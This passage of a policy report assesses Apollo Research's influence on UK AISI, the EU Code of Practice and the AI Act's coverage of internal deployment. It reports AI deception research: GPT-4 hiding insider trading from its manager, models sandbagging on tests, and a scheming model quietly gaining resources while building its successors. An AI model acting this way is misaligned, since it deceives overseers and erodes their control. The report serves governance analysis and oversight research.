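The same review contains a strong argument against moving quickly to licensing. AISI thought the science of evaluation was too young for outside tests to certify that a system is safe. A licensing authority has to grant or refuse a licence, and either decision would be difficult to justify with such tests. The authority could instead base its decision on the company's procedures, such as its security and its plans for responding to incidents. Apollo did not say in 2023 what a licence should depend on.

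### The demonstration at the summit

Apollo's best claim to have influenced the government in 2023 is its part in the summit demonstrations. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said in its second progress report that its team would give ten-minute demonstrations on the first day. These would cover misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. Apollo contributed the experiment in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip and hid this from its manager.

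It is unclear whether Apollo gave the Taskforce the idea of holding demonstrations. Apollo wrote on 4 October that it had made its summit proposals "a while back", without giving a date. The Taskforce had announced by 7 September that it was working with ARC Evals, now called METR, to assess risks before the summit. Officials were already paying for research and hosting a summit, so they probably didn't need an adviser to suggest presenting the results there.

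The format also differed from Apollo's proposal. The Taskforce planned for its own team to present, whereas Apollo had wanted each testing organisation to present its own work. The progress report does not mention a panel with critics of evaluation. Ten minutes is also little time to discuss the limits of a test, such as how much GPT-4's trading depended on pressure in the prompt.

Apollo probably changed what the delegates saw. The Taskforce could have illustrated loss of control without Apollo, because ARC Evals had tested whether models could copy themselves and adapt without human help. But a demonstration of self-copying would have given a different impression from one of a model lying to its boss. Apollo's demonstration needed no technical explanation, and it made deception, which Apollo studied, the example of how people might lose control of AI.

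The experiment also drew attention in the United States. According to Apollo Research, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, cited it in a statement for a US Senate forum. Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices insider trading, referred to it in a speech on AI and the law. Bengio's citation is weaker evidence of independent interest because he sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. No one has traced a rule to either mention, but both are public and credit Apollo's work, which is not true of the five steps.

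### The partnership

The Taskforce named Apollo as a partner in the same report of 30 October. It wrote that it had already been working with Apollo to understand the risks of losing human control over AI systems. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for sharing access to data and models, became a partner at the same time. The two additions brought the number of partner organisations to 11, with expertise in biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, according to Hogarth (2023), in *Frontier AI Taskforce*.

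The September report does not mention deception. By the end of October, the Taskforce counted it among its partners' main areas of expertise and associated it with Apollo. This link is closer than any between Apollo's written recommendations and the government's decisions. It meets the test of credit and partly meets the test of specifics, since few other organisations were testing models for deception at the time.

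Without Apollo, the Taskforce would probably still have come to the subject of deceptive models, but it might have had no tests to use. Deceptive models are a standard concern in research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, sat on the Taskforce's advisory board, and David Krueger, whose Cambridge laboratory also studied alignment, was helping to plan its research programme. Either of them could have raised the subject.

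### A contract with no public price

By May 2024, AISI had hired Apollo to build evaluations of models' ability to deceive. Apollo disclosed this in its one-year review, where it said it was building the evaluations with AISI. The review does not state the contract's value, its dates, or what AISI did with the results.

Government spending records do not fill the gap. DSIT has to publish its payments above £25,000, and for May 2024 it listed eight by AISI, worth about £1.18 million in total. Two went to the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits and the AI company Faculty. DSIT withheld the suppliers' names for the other six, worth about £723,000, or 61% of the total. Some, all or none of these six may have gone to Apollo. There are good reasons to hide who builds tests for dangerous capabilities, since a hostile government might try to steal them, but the secrecy also prevents the public from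 seeing which advisers AISI pays.

AISI's contracts with other specialists give a rough idea of the prices it was paying. In January 2024 it awarded £267,618 to Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy, without a competition. DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI's AI Safety Programmes* (2024) justifies this on the grounds that only Gryphon could supply the service. On 1 February, Pattern Labs began work on cyber evaluations under a contract also awarded without a competition. DSIT extended that contract to late April, with a revised value of £293,151 for about twelve weeks (DSIT, 2024). Apollo was struggling to raise funds that spring, so a contract of this size would have been important to it.

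Searching procurement records for Apollo's name may also miss its contracts. Until 2026, Apollo was legally a project of Rethink Priorities, its fiscal sponsor, and fiscal sponsors often sign contracts for the projects they host. In July 2025, AISI awarded Rethink Priorities UK a contract worth up to £5 million for research and evaluations on cyber and autonomous capabilities, according to DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025).

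That notice does not mention Apollo. The work might have been for Rethink Priorities' own researchers or for any project it sponsored, and the contract came too late to be the one for deception evaluations, so it would be wrong to count the money as Apollo's. Apollo or AISI could settle the question by publishing a list of their contracts with each other. Listing only the dates and values would reveal nothing about how the tests work.

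A contract is evidence that AISI valued Apollo's skills, but it is weaker evidence that AISI followed Apollo's advice. The deception contract is somewhat stronger evidence, because AISI was paying for tests of a risk that Apollo had urged the government to take seriously. If AISI used those tests on new models, Apollo helped determine what the British government looked for.

### Shared software and a shared paper

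In November 2024, Apollo adopted Inspect, AISI's free and open-source program for running evaluations. Inspect lets a tester write a task, give the model tools such as a command line, run it through many steps and grade the result automatically. Apollo had spent part of its first year building its own software for the same purpose, while AISI was building Inspect.

The choice of software affects how easily testers can check one another's work. If two organisations write their tests in the same format, one can run the other's tests without rebuilding them. This is close to what Apollo had in mind when it asked the Taskforce to be a hub for evaluation. AISI did not need legal powers to do this, but it did need software that other testers wanted to use.

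Researchers from the two organisations also co-wrote the paper on safety cases for scheming, which appeared the same month. Only one co-author was from AISI, but the paper suggests that the relationship involved some shared research as well as the purchase of tests.

### Whether AISI still needed Apollo

In June 2023, DSIT employed one full-time researcher on frontier AI, who had three years' experience. Hogarth measured the Taskforce's progress by its researchers' combined years of experience, which reached 50 by early September and 150 by the end of October. In its first-year review, AISI described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. With that many specialists, the government could presumably write many of its own tests.

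AISI wrote its own tests. It ran automated question sets and tasks for AI agents, hired experts to attack models' safeguards, and compared people with and without AI help. It began with quick automated tests and moved on to slower, more expensive methods if the results were worrying. The review lists four priorities: misuse, effects on society, autonomous systems and the strength of safeguards. It does not list deception as a priority, but Apollo's work would fit best under autonomous systems, where AISI was studying whether models could act in ways that limit human oversight.

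AISI kept buying evaluations from outside organisations even as its staff grew. In October 2024 it gave Smarter Society a £2.3 million contract to run a fund for external evaluations, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number it had. DSIT (2025) published the award almost a year later. In another procurement notice, DSIT (2025) explained that AISI was trying to stimulate the market for safety research, partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations. The £5 million contract followed in July 2025.

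It may still have reduced AISI's need for Apollo in particular. In early 2024, DSIT could claim that only one company was able to supply a service it wanted, but eighteen organisations, 13 of them small or medium-sized, bid for the July 2025 contract. The two contracts covered different work, so the comparison is loose, but AISI clearly had more suppliers to choose from by then. The institute also had staff who knew the research on scheming well enough to publish a detailed criticism of it.

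Apollo wanted the government to build expertise and fund other testers. The government did both, so it may now need Apollo less. Apollo's remaining advantage is that it has tested many companies' models for scheming and can compare them. AISI might find that experience hard to replace, but it would give Apollo influence only over how AISI tests for one risk, far less than Apollo sought in October 2023.

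### Parliament and the missing law

Apollo's plan for a regulator depended on legislation, and Britain still has no law on frontier AI. The government's September 2026 update on its AI policy listed no bill for one. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made a similar request in November, and the government had not agreed to it by the start of December.

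The ministers who received Apollo's advice left office with Sunak's government in 2024. Apollo would have had to persuade later governments as well, and each government had its own reasons to delay. Apollo lists members of both Houses among the people it has briefed. The briefings may have helped prepare MPs for the subject, but the list does not show what anyone said or whether it changed a vote. A citation in a committee's report or a member's speech would be better evidence of influence.

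The business committee's proposal also differed from Apollo's. Apollo wanted the Taskforce itself to become the regulator, so that the people who understood the tests would write and apply the rules. The MPs wanted a new regulator separate from AISI. There is a good case for separation, because AISI relies on companies to share models and information voluntarily, and they may share less with a body that can punish them. But a separate regulator would need its own legal right to information and enough technical staff to question AISI's findings. Otherwise it would depend on outside experts, a weakness Apollo's plan was meant to avoid.

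## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's Code of Practice is easier to trace than AISI's decisions because three drafts came out before the final text of 10 July 2025. Apollo took part in the drafting process, and in 2024 it published a list of policy positions that readers can compare with the final text.

### How thirteen experts wrote it

European standards bodies would normally turn the AI Act's general duties into technical detail, but that can take up to three years, and the duties for general-purpose AI were due to apply in August 2025. The Act therefore provided for a code that companies could use in the meantime.

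The AI Office chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code. It wanted independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome. The chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical ways to reduce risk, and governance within companies. Yoshua Bengio, who had cited Apollo's insider-trading experiment in the United States, chaired the technical group.

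*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) describes how the chairs gathered opinions. An opening consultation closed in September 2024 with 427 submissions, and surveys on the first and second drafts brought 354 and 336 more. The chairs also held working-group meetings and workshops for the companies that build the models, and met representatives of national governments and the European Parliament. More than 1,000 participants contributed over eleven months, according to *From Code to Compliance* (2025), a policy brief by Prović and Lisa Soder.

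The third draft, published in March 2025, contained 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to models with systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the final Code has 12, ten of them in the safety and security chapter. The chairs were simplifying the structure during drafting, so the smaller number does not by itself mean a weaker text. They missed the Act's deadline of 2 May by about ten weeks.

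An organisation like Apollo could try to influence the Code by answering the opening consultation, speaking in working-group meetings and commenting in writing on each draft. The consultation was probably the best of these opportunities, because the chairs had not yet committed to any wording. Apollo could also meet AI Office staff privately or publish research that the chairs might read. But the provider workshops were not meant for Apollo, because it was not a model provider, and none of the 13 people who decided what went into the text worked for Apollo.

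### What Apollo did

In December 2024, Apollo Research wrote that it was participating in the Code process and that implementing the AI Act had been a main focus of its governance work since July. That period covers the consultation and the first two drafts. Apollo planned to shift staff time towards the UK and the United States in 2025, so it may have had less time for the third draft and the final text, in which the chairs made some of their most disputed changes.

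In a later summary of its governance work, Apollo Research wrote that its research had "informed our input" into the Code. The research topics included the levels of access that testers need, safe harbours (promises not to punish people who test in good faith), the limits of evaluations, and ways to connect test results to decisions. Apollo has not published the input itself. It also reported meetings with the AI Office in 2024 and later, but did not say what they covered.

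Stix made part of the case publicly in an article for Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy. The article was about Europe's evaluation organisations, their funding and the rules they work under. Its title presented evaluations as good for both innovation and accountability, which was sensible because the Commission was worried about both.

Apollo also joined JTC 21, the committee on AI run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Membership could matter for longer than the Code, which the third draft describes as a possible bridge to a harmonised standard, a technical standard that companies can follow to show they comply with EU law. Prović points out that standards bodies usually allow limited public input and that their fees can exclude smaller organisations, so a seat on the committee is worth having. There is no public account of what Apollo proposed there.

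The AI Office has also sought evaluators' input in other ways. BABL AI's *European AI Office Seeks Expert Contributions for Workshop on General-Purpose AI Risks* describes an event at which testers would present their methods to officials, with loss of control among the topics. For a group like Apollo, speaking directly to the people who will judge companies' tests may be more useful than making another written submission.

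### The five policy positions and the final text

Apollo Research published *Our current policy positions* between its first-year review in May 2024 and its December update. The table compares the five positions with the final safety and security chapter.

| Apollo's position in 2024 | What the final chapter contains | What Apollo wanted that is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations are not enough alone | Risk modelling, monitoring after release, safeguards and safety margins | An explicit requirement for tests based on interpretability |
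| Test throughout a system's life | Lighter tests at set points, and a full assessment before release | A safety case before internal deployment |
| Link test results to incident data | Incidents inform risk estimates and can lead to a new assessment | A way for governments to identify and drop tests that do not work |
| Support external evaluators | Free access and protection for testing in good faith | Professional standards and certification for evaluators |
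| Governments should monitor capabilities together | Reports to the AI Office, and use of information from other countries' institutes | International red lines, licensing or treaties |

The Code is consistent with Apollo's view that a company should not rely on evaluations alone. Signatories must also study past incidents, consult experts, forecast trends and model how harm could happen. The Code's suggested testing methods include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and experiments on "model organisms", which are models that researchers give a particular fault so they can study it. Interpretability is not on the list, although Apollo wanted it to become a normal part of evaluation.

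The Code also shares a term with Apollo's advice on testing throughout a system's life. Apollo asked that risk assessments consider a system's "available affordances", meaning what it can do with its tools, permissions and opportunities. For example, a model that can browse the internet and spend money is more dangerous than the same model in a closed chat window. Apollo had developed this idea in an earlier paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*. Under the third draft of the Code, companies were to take "model affordances" into account when analysing risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the final Code lists affordances among the factors that can determine when a company must test again, along with elapsed time, computing power, stage of development and the number of people with access.

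Apollo wanted developers to make a safety case before using a system internally, but the Code requires them to finish the full assessment only before putting the model on the market. Whether the Act covers models that developers use only internally is a separate legal question.

The Code links evaluations to incident data less closely than Apollo wanted. Apollo wanted governments to compare a system's test results with the harm it later caused, so that they could stop paying for tests, or testers, that had predicted nothing. The Code makes companies collect much of the information needed for this. They have to keep incident records, use them when estimating risk, and review their framework after serious incidents or near misses. But nobody is required to check which evaluations predicted harm. The AI Office could do this with the reports it receives, and Prović expects those reports to show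 which risk assessments are predictive.

Apollo had also called for whistleblowing channels. Earlier drafts protected whistleblowers, but the final text only refers to the existing EU whistleblowing directive. Prović warns that the directive would probably not cover employees outside the EU. This is a serious gap because most of the leading developers are American.

Under the Code, external evaluators get free access to a model after its release, including its most capable versions, even those with the fewest safety restrictions. Companies must publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and cannot train on the evaluators' work without consent. They also promise not to take legal or technical action against people who test in good faith and follow rules on matters such as sensitive data. Evaluators can normally publish within 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer if publication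 would increase a systemic risk.

The Code leaves out Apollo's other ideas for the profession, which included a code of conduct, shared norms, a network of selected evaluators, eventual certification, and some means of evaluating the evaluators. These would have placed duties on organisations like Apollo, so their omission is unsurprising in a Code for model providers. The EU also supports evaluators with funding. Ideal-ist's *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04* describes a research call for new ways to test general-purpose models, partly to help the AI Office with enforcement.

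The code applies to companies, so it was never likely to achieve Apollo's aim of international monitoring. Cross-border licensing and treaties would need agreements between states. The code does allow companies to draw on information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes when they identify risks. The AI Office belongs to that network and was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests of AI agents in a joint exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Apollo attended the network's first meeting in November 2024, but governments had set up the network themselves.

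### Loss of control and outside testing in the drafts

Recital 110 of the AI Act, which explains what lawmakers meant by systemic risk, mentions unintended problems of control and alignment with human intent. Negotiators had settled that text before Apollo's first documented work on the EU, so Apollo cannot have introduced loss of control to EU law. The Code's drafters could still have dropped the subject or made it optional.

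*Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre brief, traces how the list of risks changed between drafts. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second divided risks into two tiers. Companies had to deal with those in the upper tier, which included "loss of oversight". Risks to fundamental rights and public security went into the lower tier, for "additional" consideration. Critics objected that this made it optional to consider large-scale discrimination. The third draft kept the lower tier and gave it an even weaker name.

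The final version abolished the tiers. Torchio and Goodger welcome this as the end of a hierarchy of risks, but part of the hierarchy survives. Appendix 1.4 still lists risks that every signatory must assess, including loss of control. For other risks, the company must first determine whether they are systemic. Loss of control therefore kept its privileged place throughout the arguments about the list. Apollo's own taxonomy of loss of control came later, so it could not have affected this.

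The final text also addresses deception directly. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research's article with AVERI, identifies the relevant passages. Appendix 1.3.1 covers capabilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control, such as deception, self-replication and the pursuit of power. Under Appendix 3.2, companies should test in ways that reduce the risk of the model deceiving them, for example by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Apollo had reported sandbagging by a leading model in December 2024, while the chairs were still drafting the Code. If Apollo influenced the Code's wording, these passages are among the likelier places.

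External evaluation was harder to keep in the Code because many companies opposed strict rules on risk. Torchio and Goodger report that the requirement remained in the final text. A company that releases a new model with systemic risk must have outsiders assess it, unless the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies.

That exception could be narrow or broad. It makes sense for a slightly altered version of a model that outsiders have already examined, but a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has a reason to describe its new model as similar to the old one. Torchio and Goodger think that competition will limit such claims, since companies want each release to look different from the last. That may be too optimistic, because a company can advertise a model as far more useful while telling the regulator that it is no more dangerous.

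The Code falls furthest short of what Apollo now wants on depth of access. For a company's own testers, Appendix 3.4 mentions access to the model's chain of thought and, where appropriate, its activations (the internal states it produces as it works). Apollo wants external evaluators to receive equivalent access unless the company can show that they do not need it. It also wants them to be able to fine-tune the model and use any method the company has for suppressing the model's awareness of being tested.

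Apollo's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If a company's staff need to look inside a model to find out whether it recognises a test, outsiders need at least the same access to check their conclusion. The main objection is that deeper access gives more people a chance to leak or steal valuable information. Apollo suggests isolated testing environments but leaves the technical details to future research. It asks the AI Office to make the change through guidelines on what counts as "state of the art" access, which would avoid reopening the Code.

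### Did Apollo make a difference?

Apollo could have influenced the Code, since it was working on the AI Act while the chairs were collecting their first submissions. Some of its positions reappear in the chairs' text. However, Apollo's submissions are unpublished, so readers cannot match a particular request to the draft in which a clause first appeared. Apollo could easily fix this by publishing them with any confidential passages removed.

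Some of the specifics match too. "Affordances" is a less common word than "testing" or "transparency", though psychologists and designers have used it for decades and other AI researchers use it too. Safe harbours appear in both Apollo's list of subjects and the Code, but researchers who test AI models had been asking for such protection for some time. The clause on deceptive models is closest to Apollo's expertise. Together, these matches are better evidence than any general agreement about evaluations, but they would not identify Apollo as the source if it were not on the list of participants.

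Apollo has not been officially credited with influencing the Code. The chairs thank hundreds of participants collectively, and Apollo's accounts of its own influence do not cite an official acknowledgement. The European Commission has, however, acknowledged that six scientific reports on assessing GPAI models informed its guidelines on which providers the rules cover. Technopolis Group, a research consultancy, describes its earlier work for the AI Office on preparing the Code.

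The main weakness in Apollo's claim is that many others wanted the same things. Prović lists the G7's Hiroshima Process, British guidance, the US risk management framework and companies' commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit, all of which recommend risk management, model evaluations and some form of outside scrutiny. In her view, the Code mainly gives legal weight to norms that already had wide support.

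Much of the Code also appears in companies' own documents. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety section with public documents from over a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and reports on new models. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

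A precedent does not prove where the drafters got a clause, though, and Apollo may have influenced some of the precedents. In its December 2024 update, Apollo wrote that it was advising leading AI companies on their safety frameworks. Its ideas could have passed from those frameworks into the Code without the drafters knowing their origin. This is speculative and would be very hard to prove, but it means that a clause could reflect both industry precedent and Apollo's influence.

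Even without Apollo, the Code would probably have had a chapter on evaluations, loss of control and external testing. Apollo may have made some passages more precise, especially those on models that deceive their testers. It may also have helped to keep external assessment in the text by showing that outsiders could do the work, since officials would find it harder to require a service that nobody offered.

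### Industry's access to the drafting

The model providers had more access to the Commission than Apollo did, which may have given them more influence. In April 2025, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that industry enjoyed privileged access to meetings with the Commission and had workshops of its own. Torchio and Goodger find this concerning. They add that experts in the working groups noticed the Commission becoming less open around the time of the third draft. The US administration was also trying to influence the discussions.

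The workshops can reasonably be defended, because providers have to carry out the measures, and drafters who do not ask them what is feasible may write rules that fail. The chairs openly listed the workshops in the third draft, and the people deciding the text had no financial interest in it. Prović argues that independent chairs weighing comments from a broad forum could be more accessible and legitimate than traditional standard-setting, though she concedes that wide participation can become performative. She is not a disinterested judge, since she works for the AI Office, which organised the process.

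The final text suggests that companies won some of the arguments. Between the third draft and the final version, the chairs removed whistleblower protections and a requirement for companies to assess the adequacy of their own measures. They kept external assessment and public summaries of companies' safety documents. Torchio and Goodger criticise the late concessions but judge that the Commission mostly managed the process skilfully and reached an acceptable compromise.

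Providers could explain their objections to the chairs in workshops arranged for that purpose, while Apollo had to make its case among hundreds of other participants or privately to officials who were not writing the text. The lost clauses are not enough to conclude that the workshops caused the losses, since companies and the US government were applying pressure in many other ways.

### Signatures and enforcement

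Most of the companies whose models Apollo tests have signed the Code. OpenAI and Mistral were among the first to commit to it, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon also joined. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Prović warns that companies that show compliance another way may face closer scrutiny.

The stricter rules are meant to apply to only a few companies. Prović reports that the Code's drafters expected them to cover between 5 and 15 providers at any time, while about 33 models had passed the Act's computing threshold by July 2025. She calls this a discrepancy, but one company can have several such models, so the number of providers may be closer to the expected range than the model count suggests.

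The AI Office indicated that it would be more lenient with signatories when considering fines, which can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission was using the prospect of its enforcement powers in its dealings with companies even before those powers began in August 2026. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a new model while EU institutions were still pressing Anthropic for access to Claude Mythos. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos "if needed".

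As far as public reports show, the Commission has not yet fined a provider or ordered a recall under these rules. It also has not publicly settled how much access external evaluators must have, or how different a new model must be before the "similarly safe" exception stops applying. The first disputes over these questions may shape the clauses' meaning more than the drafting did.

The AI Office will need technical staff to win those disputes. Torchio and Goodger want it to hire more, and point to AISI's 250 employees as an example. The Office can also consult the Scientific Panel. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*, the panel is a group of 60 experts who can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on evaluating models. The next review of the Code, due by 2027, will give Apollo another opportunity to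 ask for changes.

### The contract for loss of control

The AI Office is also paying outsiders to help it judge companies' models. In spring 2025 the Commission opened a €9,080,000 tender, divided into six lots, as The EU AI Act Newsletter reported. Five lots cover particular risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and harms to society. The sixth is for software to test AI agents. Bids were due by 25 August (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*).

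The loss-of-control lot was worth €1.8 million, according to the LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*. That is roughly a third of the maximum value of AISI's July 2025 contract with Rethink Priorities UK. The post's description of the lot mentions systems that become deceptive or hard to align with human values, which closely matches what Apollo researches.

The work would give a contractor considerable influence. Under the European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), contractors for the five risk lots will run workshops with the AI Office and produce scenarios of harm and thresholds for judging it. They will also build evaluations that only the Commission can see, prepare a standard procedure for assessing risk, and brief officials regularly on new models and incidents. This role is more direct than that of an adviser who submits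 a consultation response that officials may not read.

Several winners have announced their selection. The American research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) reported in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would lead the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for three years. Its partners include SaferAI, which works on risk management, and SecureBio (2026), which develops the biological tests. FAR.AI will also help with the lot on manipulation. Technopolis Group won the lot on harms to society.

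None of these announcements names the winner of the loss-of-control lot. METR would be a plausible winner because it tests how well models act on their own, and it received a Commission contract in late 2025, but The Irish Times did not link that contract to a particular lot. Apollo Research has not announced that it won the lot. In May 2026, Apollo described its governance work in some detail without mentioning a contract with the AI Office, and the new office it was planning was in Washington.

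The answer matters because the Code lets each company define its own tiers of acceptable risk. The AI Office needs its own standard to challenge a company's choice, and the holder of this contract will help write the standard for loss of control.

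## Does the EU AI Act cover AI used only inside its developer?

The AI Office's standards for loss of control will achieve little if a company can avoid them by never releasing its most capable model. Since April 2025, Apollo has warned about internal deployment, the use of AI only inside its developer. The AI Act does not state whether it covers internal deployment, so Apollo published a legal memorandum on the question in December 2025 and revised it the next month. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, called the question open but concluded that the Act usually applies.

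### Why Apollo worries about internal use

Developers have every new model before anyone else can use it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argued that companies are likely, for commercial reasons, to keep more of their best systems to themselves, some of them permanently. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that does some of their work helps the company build a better model. The leading company can then extend its lead, so it has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors.

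Internal systems can also be more dangerous than public ones. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, an MIT analysis, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to do things no company would let a public chatbot do, such as read the company's private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

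Stix and colleagues focused on two dangers. The first is that a company unknowingly uses a scheming model to build the model's successors, or even to do the company's safety research, and the model gains access to more and more resources without anyone noticing. Apollo described this danger in more detail in 2026. The second is that AI research speeds up so much inside one company that the company gains, unnoticed, enough power to threaten democratic institutions.

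Much of the evidence in April 2025 consisted of predictions by company executives. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By January 2026, Kwon and Casper could cite his statement that AI generated about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had set a goal of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and that September OpenAI said it had met the goal by its own measurements. These claims come from the companies themselves. They support Apollo's premise that models would soon help to build other models, but they do not show that any such model is scheming.

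Stix and colleagues admitted that outsiders know very little about how companies use their systems internally. This makes the danger hard to prove, but it is also a good argument for requiring companies to disclose more. Their recommendations were addressed to the companies:

- Test for scheming before using a system internally, and have controls ready in case the tests miss it.
- Limit which employees can use the system, and for what.
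- Set up a team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it.
- Tell selected government agencies what the system can do before using it.
- Plan with governments for emergencies.

They suggested that governments could offer energy and better security in exchange for this information. The report did not ask for new EU legislation. It reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the EU and the United States and found that "deploy" could often mean more than public release. Pistillo's memorandum developed the European part of that work.

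Stix also wrote an article for TIME with Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired the technical working group for the EU's Code of Practice. A magazine article could reach politicians who would not read a long report, and Bengio is much better known than anyone at Apollo.

### Models on their way to release

The Act places duties on companies before they release a model, but whether it covers internal deployment is a separate question. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training on huge amounts of data. A company that can foresee that a model will pass the Act's computing threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, sometimes before training starts. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life.

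The guidelines also treat everything a company develops from the same pre-training run as one model, so an unrestricted version that only employees use would legally be the same model as the restricted version on sale. If the Commission applies this consistently, a company that sells any version in the EU will also have to consider the risks of its internal versions. That would address much of Apollo's concern without relying on any of Pistillo's arguments.

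Under Measure 7.1 of the Code of Practice, a company's report to the AI Office must also describe how it has used a model internally to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But the company only has to complete the full assessment before release, so it could first use the model for months to develop its successor.

Pistillo sets these duties aside because they concern models that the Act already covers. He asks whether a company has any duties for a model that it never puts on the EU market in the ordinary sense. The answer will matter more if Stix and colleagues are right that companies will keep some of their best systems for internal use permanently.

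### Four routes into the Act

Article 2 defines the Act's scope, and Pistillo finds four phrases in it that could cover internal deployment. All four concern AI systems, which are models combined with the software, tools and permissions that let them act. The main objection is based on the Act's separate wording for models.

The best of the four is in Article 2(1)(a), which covers providers "putting into service AI systems" in the Union. The Act defines this as supplying a system to a deployer for first use, or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. A developer that gives an AI tool to its own staff in Paris seems to fit this definition. The words "own use" would be hard to explain if lawmakers had meant to exclude everything a provider does with its own system.

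Pistillo accepts that the meaning of "in the Union" is unclear, since a system used in Paris may run on servers in Texas. Another difficulty is that the Act identifies a system's intended purpose from documents such as instructions and sales material, which an internal tool may not have. He answers that if a company means to use the system internally, internal use is its intended purpose. That is sensible, but it extends a definition written for products that come with instructions.

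Article 2(1)(a) also covers "placing on the market". The Act defines this as making a system available in the Union for the first time, which includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. It does not define commercial activity, so Pistillo looks at other EU rules. The Commission's Blue Guide, a manual on product law, describes it as providing goods in a business-related context. A 2023 regulation on deforestation includes goods that a trader uses in its own business. On this reading, a company that gives its employees a coding assistant would be placing it on the market, even though the phrase would not mean that in ordinary English.

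Pistillo has doubts about this argument because it would leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service. Lawmakers presumably used two phrases to mean two different things. The deforestation rule can also be used against the argument, because it shows that EU lawmakers can mention a trader's own business when they want to include it.

He also relies on the European Commission's guidelines, which he says list a model "used for *internal processes*" as an example of placing on the market. He leaves out that the Commission included internal processes only if they are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if they affect people's rights in the Union. The law firm Freshfields gave the full example in *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (July 2025), so companies' lawyers will know about these conditions. The omission makes the memorandum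 look less careful than it otherwise is.

The third route, Article 2(1)(b), covers deployers who are established or located in the Union. A deployer is a person or organisation "using an AI system under its authority", and the definition makes no exception for one that also built the system. A European developer such as Mistral would clearly be a deployer of its own internal tools. Pistillo suggests that American developers' staff in the EU could qualify. This is less convincing, because employees normally use a tool under their employer's authority, so an Irish subsidiary would be a better candidate than its employees.

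A company that counts as a deployer may still have few duties under the Act. Most deployer duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and an ordinary coding assistant is not high-risk.

Article 2(1)(c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". Output includes predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. Pistillo imagines a foreign company that automates its AI research abroad and sends the results to European staff, who use them in their work. The wording fits this case, but it also fits a trivial one, in which an American company's AI tool drafts a memo that somebody reads in the Brussels office, so a court might interpret it more narrowly. The article also applies only the rules for AI systems, not the duty to test for loss of control, which is in the rules for models.

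### The separate wording for models

Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models" but does not mention putting those models into service. A developer could argue that lawmakers left this out deliberately, so that giving a model to employees would not trigger the duties. The definition of a general-purpose AI model would support this argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

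Pistillo replies that companies rarely use a model on its own. To write code or run experiments, a model needs tools, permissions and computing power, and once it has them it is part of an AI system. Under Recital 97 of the Act, if a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". The Commission repeats this in its guidelines. So if giving the system to staff in the EU counts as putting it into service, the Act covers the model as well.

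This is a good argument, but it holds only if the argument about own use does too. Pistillo adds that otherwise the Act would, strangely, cover weaker internal systems but not those built on the most capable models. He acknowledges in a footnote that this might fit with the generally lighter duties the Act places on model providers. But it would be an odd result for rules about systemic risk.

### The exception for purely internal processes

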